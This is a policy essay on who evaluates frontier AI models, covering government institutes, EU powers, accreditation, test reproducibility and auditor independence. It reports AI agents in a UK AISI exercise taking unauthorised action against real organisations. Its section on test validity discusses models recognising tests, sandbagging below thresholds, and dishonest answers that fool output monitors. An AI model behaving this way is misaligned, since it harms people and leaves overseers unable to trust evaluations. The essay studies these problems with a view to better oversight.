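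The test is weaker evidence about the rating. Zero Energy is a single simulated network with nobody defending it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI intended. The test bears mainly on the second part of OpenAI's definition, because it did not involve many real critical systems. The models' cyber safeguards were also off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do.

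UK AISI also agreed with OpenAI, which had already given its model the most serious rating. A case where a developer called a model safe and a public tester disagreed would be more revealing, but voluntary agreements don't specify what would happen then.

Still, the exercise is encouraging for anyone who wants a public body to judge when rivals should pause. Testing took four days, so a verdict could arrive before a launch, although in this case the public saw the results about two weeks after the launch. Building the test took longer, and it is now much less useful because some models pass it every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". UK AISI will need a harder test to measure the next model.

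### Joint testing by several governments

Government institutes from several countries work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents by Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. It does not list the United States as a participant. UK AISI led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

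Singapore's part worked like this:

1. The institutes gathered 79 tasks about fraud and 79 about leaks. Most came from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones.
2. They translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and native speakers checked the translations.
3. Two models attempted the tasks as agents, with imitation tools that could not affect the real world.
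4. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely.
5. People then judged the same behaviour, so that the institutes could see how often the automatic judges got it wrong.

An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, but it failed a harmless task if it refused, so it couldn't score well by refusing everything. If all 158 tasks ran in all nine languages on both agents, the institutes had 2,844 attempts to judge. Few institutes would have the staff to do this in nine languages on their own.

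Step 5 is very important for any agreement that ties a pause to a test score. It can catch grading mistakes like the one made on Claude Opus 4's advice to a landlord, and measure how common such mistakes are in each language.

The results are of little use for holding a developer to account, because the report labels the four models only as A, B, C and D. Seah and colleagues say they mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than to produce scores. They learned that little suitable material exists, so the institutes had to turn questions written for chatbots into tasks for agents, for example by changing "how can I do this" into "do this for me". Translating the software tools was harder than translating the tasks, and the participants had to agree on which parts of the code to leave unchanged.

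Smaller partnerships have been more willing to name models. According to AISI, the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That result was clear and mattered to both governments, but it was also politically easy for them to publish.

### The European Union's legal powers

Unlike American and British testers, who have to ask for access, the European Union can demand it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If that is not enough to tell whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission's AI Office does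 most of this work.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why developers give access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The law requires it |
| Can demand information | No | No | Yes |
| Can bring in outside experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with legal rights of access |
| Can stop a model | No, but other officials have used export controls | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

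The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million.

A separate code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception makes the shortage of evaluators more serious, because the shortage could allow developers to avoid outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though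 the Act still applies to Meta's models.

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to bring into line models that were on the market before August 2025. Four months is too short for the Commission to gather evidence, evaluate a model, hear the developer's reply and defend an order in court. Nobody yet knows whether it would withdraw a popular American model from the market, or how the US government would respond.

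European law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may also miss some of the most important models if developers use them only in-house or share them with just a few American partners. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that the EU was pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos for its cyber defence, while the NSA was already using it.

### Money, staff and accidents

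CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit of one developer costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for at most ten such audits a year. In six months, METR raised commitments worth seven times CAISI's annual budget.

The Next Web put CAISI's staff at fewer than 200. With close to 200 people, $10 million would come to about $50,000 each before any spending on equipment, so either the number is much lower or other budgets pay many of the staff. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its expertise now. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. The request may be sincere, but it means a company that CAISI examines is lobbying to increase CAISI's budget.

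Limited computing power may be a smaller problem than it looks for some tests. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy came to about $2,000 in model usage. Skilled people spent five months building the network, which must have cost far more. But UK AISI has found that agents can do harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so an agency that limits it tightly may underestimate a model.

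Government testers can also cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Most of these actions came from Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, the developer OpenAI had not named in its own account. UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but the most serious attempts were stopped only after people noticed something suspicious and intervened.

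The institute had long accepted the risk of open internet access, and it admitted that it was too slow to reconsider that decision as models improved. Its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, but no one was watching the exercise as it ran. In some runs, faulty instructions had also made the task look impossible. The institute has since promised live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

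Private testers make similar mistakes, as Irregular did with Meta's model. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, published a technical report and planned an independent review by METR. This openness compares well with most companies' disclosures, and an agency that feared embarrassing its ministers might have said less.

### Political pressure

A government agency is financially independent of the developer but depends on politicians. In April 2026 the White House chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then pushed him out after four days. Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. The Next Web reported that the White House removed him because of his link to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

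The White House knew Burns had worked at Anthropic when it chose him, and he had already given up the stock. A government could reasonably hesitate to let a former Anthropic employee judge the company's competitors, but rules on conflicts of interest would have settled that concern before anyone offered him the job.

His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months without giving a reason, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The head of NIST has since been acting director. In November the Associated Press quoted two former officials who said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

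Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that the AI industry dislikes. No one has produced evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because so little has been published. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, since even with good funding, a director who can lose the job in four days has little reason to publish a result that would anger the White House.

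### When a tester can also block a release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It also creates a clearing house where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws. The order says that it creates no mandatory licence, and Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without a law from Congress authorising it.

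Within weeks, two developers had found it hard to say no:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls against Anthropic, which withdraws its two most advanced models |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that, under government pressure, it will first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government has vetted |
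| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| August | The administration finishes the testing framework but does not publish it |

The action against Anthropic began as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly described the framework as voluntary "in name only".

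Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to how the administration did it, with no clear rule and after the model was already public. The article also suggests that the real motive was a feud over military uses of Claude. The feud was real, but it does not explain why the government also limited OpenAI's model two weeks later. Officials may simply have feared what the new models could do. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government has published neither the test results nor the standard the models failed to meet.

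The administration's main answer is that the order says participation is voluntary. It justified the action against Anthropic on security grounds. OpenAI said cooperating was the best route to a wider release, although RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this process to become the long-term default. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI in November, the White House pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, but did not answer the specific questions.

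These points about the law are fair, but they barely address the pressure on developers. The government is a large customer, and it has used export controls once. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts. A developer in that position may well treat a government request as an order.

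Opponents of government vetting expect it to get worse over time. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls releases could demand other concessions, including limits on models' output. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* predicts that the rules would come to protect large developers from new competitors. A large company can survive a month's delay more easily than a start-up can. AEI would rather let industry standards develop from experience, but that could mean waiting for a serious accident before adopting them.

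Giving the department that tests models the power to block their release would also weaken the testing. CAISI gets its best evidence when a developer hands over a model without safeguards and answers questions frankly. A developer will be less frank if the same department might use the answers to ban its product. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the threshold for blocking a release, giving the decision to officials outside the testing team, and letting developers appeal to a court. Developers would still have reason to fear a bad result, but they would know in advance which results could block a release.

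### Whom the public trusts

Elections may give government testers a stronger claim to decide, but people do not necessarily trust them. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about testing more directly. About 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests, far more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. The wording probably raised that figure, since few people object to experts described as independent. Both surveys also predate the hacking incidents and government interventions of 2026, which may have shifted opinion in either direction.

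A body such as UK AISI is also hard to classify. Its staff are government employees, but many are also specialists with no financial stake in the models they test. People who distrust politicians might trust these specialists if they could see the findings, including those that embarrassed the government.

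## The view that accreditation would come too early

Sceptics doubt that anybody knows how to test a frontier model properly, which supporters of accreditation and of government testing both assume. They argue that an accreditation body can only confirm that an evaluator is competent at a known method, and nobody has settled the methods for testing frontier AI. They also argue that an official badge on weak work can do harm, because people who trust the badge stop checking for themselves.

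Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from people who want accreditation. Shea Brown, who would build accreditation before anything else, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to evaluate and that it is "very, very difficult to do a repeatable test" of them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, said in the same article that she has to help every client define a good result. If every client has its own definition, nobody can compare two evaluators' results, and an accreditation body has no common method for examining evaluators.

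### What a laboratory must show about its tests

A test is repeatable if the same people, using the same equipment on the same item, get nearly the same result. It is reproducible if a different laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, gets nearly the same result. It is valid if it measures what the customer cares about.

Suppose a laboratory boils a kettle dry ten times, and the kettle always switches itself off after eight to nine seconds. The test is repeatable. If a laboratory in another country gets the same result, the test is also reproducible. But if most kettle fires start in the cord, both laboratories could agree perfectly and still tell shoppers very little about fires, because the test is valid for the switch but measures fire risk poorly.

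### Running the same test again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation over 60,000 attempts by six agents, which combined three models with two versions of the software that lets a model use tools. Depending on the agent, scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning the models' randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text, and the differences grew because each step built on the previous ones.

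Suppose several developers agree to pause work if a model completes half the tasks in a hacking test, and a new model completes 48% on average. One run might give 46% and the next 51%, so the variation between runs could decide whether they pause.

The same study found a much larger gap, of up to 24.9 points, between an optimistic score, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and a pessimistic score, which requires every attempt to succeed. The optimistic score is the better guide to misuse, because a criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, while the pessimistic score is more useful to a hospital that needs an agent to work every time. An evaluator that reports a single score without saying which it used could mislead people about the risk of misuse or about reliability.

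Safety test results also vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes running one safety benchmark five times on the same model. The results varied enough that a researcher's conclusion might depend on which run they used.

This is the easiest of the three problems to fix. Averaging sixteen independent runs cuts the random error to a quarter of a single run's. The extra runs can be cheap, as they were on UK AISI's simulated network. Repetition is harder when each run takes weeks or needs human volunteers, as many tests of biological weapons risk do.

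### Other teams and other settings

Different teams can get different results for the same model even when they think they are running the same test. *SafetyRepro* (2026) tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three widely used testing packages, including UK AISI's own, using the same settings and 300 examples from each of three well-known benchmarks. The packages scored different things under the same test names, so their results were not equivalent. On every benchmark in the study's wider comparisons, changing only the settings could reverse which of two models looked safer.

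*Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports a milder result. It reran fourteen public benchmarks on three models and compared the scores answer by answer with the official records. On a benchmark of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which is roughly what ordinary randomness would produce, and the mismatches may partly cancel out in the average. On another benchmark, no comparison was possible because the official and local runs had drawn different examples from the same collection, even though they followed the same recipe. These were simple question-and-answer tests with public instructions. In a hacking test, far more can differ between teams, such as the tools, the time limit and the network layout.

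Choices made after the test can also affect the results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model versions by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then checked the ranking. Several results depended on undocumented choices, including how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable. The study is narrow, but anyone who tests agents has to choose a time limit.

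Outsiders usually cannot even try to reproduce developers' own safety claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) rates the reproducibility of these claims as "near zero", because developers do not publish a method that anyone could trace. That rating is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it comes from a paper that argues for stricter rules. Secrecy is a different problem from bad science, and accreditation would help with it. An accreditor could require an evaluator to keep its exact settings on file and let a second evaluator repeat the work in confidence.

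### Tests that a model can recognise

The sceptics' strongest argument is about validity. Suppose a model takes unauthorised action in 5% of its real tasks, but detects nine out of ten tests and takes no unauthorised action in those. Evaluators would measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Ten laboratories could repeat the test and all get the same wrong figure, and running it more often would only make them more confident in that figure.

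A model might also underperform deliberately to stay below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to look for this together. They also want developers to promise not to keep test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent, and suggest that auditors hide distinctive "canary" data in their tests to detect later whether a model was trained on them. These two safeguards would help against memorised tests, but they would not stop a capable model from working out that an unfamiliar situation is artificial. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs of this, but they don't always get to read it, as UK AISI found with GPT-5.

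A test can also exaggerate the danger. The NeurIPS paper cites work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that respond to harmful requests with dishonest answers, which look harmful but are of little use to the person asking. These answers fooled every automatic output monitor the team tried, so an evaluator relying on such a monitor would record a successful jailbreak even though the attacker had got little of use.

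### Filters that evaluators cannot see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a policy of detecting requests about building frontier language models and making the model's help less effective without telling the user. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complained that undisclosed filters in the model left evaluators unable to tell whether it could not do something or a filter was blocking it.

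Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Those small numbers are not very reassuring, because an organisation testing whether a model can automate AI research sends the requests the filter was looking for. The filter could have weakened the evidence on one of the most important risks while leaving nearly every ordinary customer unaffected.

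After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic said on 11 June that it would make these safeguards visible and told Wired "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize", as Willison reported the same day. It did not drop the restrictions.

Fable 5's other filters, for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, were visible but still caused trouble. A flagged question got either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, shows how much depended on the way evaluators counted these cases. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions in two ways:

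| How Vals AI counted a refusal | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Let Opus 4.8 answer instead | 93.18% | 2nd |
| As a wrong answer | 55.56% | 94th |

Both scores are correct, but neither measures what Fable 5 itself knows. On another test, which gives agents long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and the evaluators had to find some of the switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

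An accreditation body could require every evaluator to state how it counted refusals, which would clear up the Vals AI case. A hidden filter is a harder problem, since an evaluator can't report something it doesn't know about. Only the developer, or an embedded assessor who has seen the system from the inside, can reveal it.

### Too few evaluators

By one estimate, only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI full time. METR has struggled to hire even though it has raised funds successfully, so money is probably not the main constraint.

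The wider assurance industry is much bigger. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people. Few of these companies are likely to know how to test whether a model could help someone work with a pathogen. British firms told the government that they struggle to find people with all the skills they need. They mostly train auditors themselves because useful courses are scarce and expensive.

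Sceptics can reasonably worry that accreditation would take people away from testing, since an accreditation body needs assessors who understand the work. Suppose there are 300 evaluators in 30 organisations, and four experts spend six weeks a year assessing each organisation. The assessments would take 720 weeks of expert time a year, equivalent to about 16 full-time jobs, or roughly 5% of the field. This is a real loss of testing time, but I would not consider it decisive if the assessments caught even a few bad evaluators.

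Brundage and colleagues would increase the supply of auditors by training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs on an audit, such as technical analysis, so accreditation would not shut out newcomers. However, a graduate student who hopes to work for a developer has a conflict of interest when auditing it.

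### The British government's decision to wait

The British government considered the question in its September 2025 roadmap, which covers AI assurance generally rather than only frontier models. It compared three ways to raise the quality of the market:

| What an official scheme would recognise | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Individual professionals | Customers could see that a firm employs qualified people | Training and an agreed list of skills do not exist yet |
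| Assurance processes, such as a method for bias audits | Services would be more consistent between firms | Certification is slow and costly, and could suggest agreement on methods where there is none |
| Assurance firms, through accreditation | Firms would gain credibility, including abroad | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

The government chose to start with professionals because it judged that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from certifying processes or accrediting firms. It also thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. A voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills would come first. Certification or a register would follow, perhaps beginning with auditors.

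Progress has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, ministers announced the group that will write the code. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* explains that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, whose members include UKAS and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. The group's first-year tasks include the code, the skills framework, a registration process and a list of the information that assurance firms need from their customers. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the work on information as still under way.

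The government has also paid for research on measurement. In January 2026, NPL announced a Centre for AI Measurement, which has a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax, according to the notice on Find a Tender (2026). In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the page for an event on 10 November, NPL promises repeatable and comparable tests, and methods for defining what a test measures and how uncertain the result is. Sceptics want this work done before anyone is accredited. But the contract runs until March 2030, and the companies that signed the White House accord have to hire their auditors this month.

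Certifying professionals first does not really avoid the sceptics' objection, because a certified person, like an accredited firm, can be competent only at methods that exist. The better defence of the government's choice is that honesty, statistical skill and knowledge of how to handle evidence go out of date more slowly than any particular test.

Britain did go ahead with accreditation where it had a standard to use. The UKAS programme for firms that certify AI management systems has Schellman in its first group and twelve more organisations in its second. The certificates cover a company's procedures rather than its models.

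### New York City's bias audits

New York City required audits of hiring software before anyone had agreed how to do them. Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and sex bias, and publish a summary of the results. The rules specify some of the statistics, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

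For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13, or 3%. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

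The published audits had serious weaknesses. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 they could find up to November 2024. The central figure in each is the impact ratio. If 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants advance to the next stage, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though the city's law sets no minimum.

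Even this simple calculation was not reproducible. The law compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data was a bigger problem, and affected 83% of the audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men advance and 45 of 100 women do, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150 and the ratio would be 0.6. If it advanced them all instead, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the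 rest, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty, and most of the audits did not report any.

Some audits barely tested the software, and at least one auditor used scores from a random number generator. The law also let employers rely on data pooled from other companies, so an employer could publish an audit that included no data on its own applicants.

New York City reviewed 32 companies' audits under its AI hiring law and found one problem. When the state comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits, they found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

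#### What a pass was worth

These audits still reassured people. When the law took effect, some news outlets wrote that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and sexual bias. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case where that auditor gave a failing result. Another audit used only invented test data and marked every result green.

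False assurance does harm when it replaces a better check. Suppose a hospital's staff would catch half of the dangerous faults in an AI system, but they skip their tests because the system has an official mark. If the evaluator behind the mark catches only 30%, the hospital is less safe than if its staff had run the tests. The evaluator has to be better than the checks its mark replaces, which may be fairly hard when the customers are large and have skilled staff.

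People can overestimate an evaluator even when it isn't accredited. Some people once took METR for an auditor, and it had to explain that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

New York's experience is only partly an argument against accreditation, since the city never accredited its auditors. A supervisor that reviewed their work might have stopped the random scores and the dubious passes. But Gerchick and colleagues think only a few of the weaknesses came from breaking the rules. An accredited auditor could have pooled the data and left out the missing applicants while complying with the law. Better rules would have had to come before accreditation, or at least at the same time.

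### Accrediting narrow tasks first

Supporters of accreditation can accept much of this and still want to start now. They would accredit evaluators only for narrow tasks, require them to state the scope and likely error in every report, and let the accreditation expire quickly.

For example, an evaluator might report that one version of a model, with its safeguards off, broke into a particular simulated network in 12 of 40 attempts. The evaluator would add that two of the failures were refusals, that nobody was defending the network, and that the true success rate is probably between 18% and 45%. The report would expire when the developer changed the model or its tools. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the developer refused.

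This largely answers the objection about repeatability, because the evaluator has to run the test often enough to estimate its error. It also partly answers the one about reproducibility, because an accreditation body could give several evaluators the same model and evidence, then publish how far their conclusions differed. Very little evidence of this kind exists for frontier models, and a small accreditation scheme would probably produce it sooner than waiting would. For narrow tasks, then, accreditation doesn't seem premature to me.

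The reply is weaker against the concern about false assurance. A careful statement of scope protects only the people who read it, and evaluators' customers will tend to shorten it to "independently tested" on their sales pages. To prevent this, the accreditation body would have to ban general words such as "safe" and "passed", and suspend evaluators that let their customers use them.

Accreditation that expires quickly keeps an evaluator from relying on last year's method, but someone has to enforce the expiry. New York requires a new audit every year, yet Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Yearly renewal also takes more of the scarce experts' time than the longer cycles of ordinary accreditation do.

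None of this solves the problem of models that recognise tests, which affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the evaluator learns that it can, whether or not the model knew the network was simulated. If the model fails, or behaves well throughout, the evaluator learns much less. An accreditation body could therefore begin with tests that demonstrate a dangerous ability. It should not yet accredit anyone to conclude that a model lacks such an ability, or that it will behave well outside the test.

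## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the company it examines

An evaluator with a perfectly good test can still shade its report to keep a client happy. An accreditation body can ask about shares, consulting work and relatives, but an evaluator with nothing to declare may still worry that the company won't invite it back. Calling an evaluator "independent" therefore doesn't tell a reader much. It is more useful to ask who holds each of six powers:

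- Selection: who picks the evaluator?
- Payment: who pays, and could a bad report cost the evaluator its fee or its next contract?
- Scope: who decides which questions the evaluator asks?
- Access: who decides what the evaluator sees, and does the company know when it is coming?
- Editing: who can change, cut or delay the report?
- Dismissal: who can end the work, and at how much notice?

An outsider could answer most of these questions by reading the contract. But developers and evaluators nearly always negotiate their contracts privately, case by case, and Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public rarely see the terms.

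### What a favourable report is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer says its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that this is false. An honest evaluator approves 95% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones, because even good testers miss things. If it approves this claim, the chance that the claim is false falls to:

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%

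A captured evaluator, meaning one that has come to serve the company it examines, might approve 90% of false claims. After its approval, the chance is:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 19%

The reader started at 20%, so the captured evaluator's approval provides almost no evidence. The two evaluators approve true claims equally often and differ only in how often they reject false ones. A favourable report is therefore informative only to the extent that the evaluator is willing to give an unfavourable one. Desai makes the same point less formally, writing that the real test of oversight comes when an assessor finds something the developer would rather not hear.

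Usually the reader doesn't know which kind of evaluator wrote the report. If the two kinds seem equally likely, an approved claim still has about a 13% chance of being false, more than double the chance if the reader knew the evaluator was honest. Honest evaluators face this doubt too, so they should want rules that let them prove their honesty.

A long run of approvals can be a sign that an evaluator is captured. With these numbers, the honest evaluator rejects one claim in five and the captured one rejects about one in seventeen, so the chance of approving ten claims in a row is about 11% for the honest evaluator and about 54% for the captured one. But if developers submit only claims they are sure of, an honest evaluator will also approve nearly all of them.

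### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different rules can make evaluators more honest comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required outside audits since 1996. Every year, a factory that could pollute heavily hires a private audit firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

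Gujarat already had forms of accreditation and rotation, and its rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

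Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and put a randomly chosen half under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
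2. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

#### False reports

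The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't know their readings might be checked. At these plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

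Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The published figures also allow a rough calculation of what an auditor's "within the limit" was worth, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that were really over the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
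| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

Under the old rules, a favourable report lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%. Under the new rules, it lowered the chance from 39% to 8%. Auditors under the old rules were much like the captured evaluators in the example above, and those under the new rules were much like the honest ones, but many were the same firms. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

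Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings at these plants fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

#### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

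The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. They had the most to fear, since the regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities when its readings were more than ten times the limit, but rarely when they were slightly over. An honest report seems to have changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the regulator was likely to act on it, which is discouraging for voluntary schemes that attach no penalty to a bad report.

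Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

#### Which reform did the work?

The experiment showed that the reforms worked as a package, but because it tested them all together, nobody knows how much random assignment, the central fund or the repeat checks would have achieved alone.

Each of these measures probably depended on the others. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business, even with some repeat checks. If the central fund had paid more but nobody had checked the readings, an auditor could have pocketed the extra money. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid too little to cover the measurements, they would have had a reason to skip them.

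The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations more than the trend predicted. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else might have caused the rise. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked another of their clients in that group.

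Under the old system, certification and a three-year limit on auditors had been in force for years, yet about a third of the readings that auditors called compliant were violations. Certification and rotation may have helped, but they weren't enough while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Small textile factories are also very different from AI developers.

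### Factory audits for big brands

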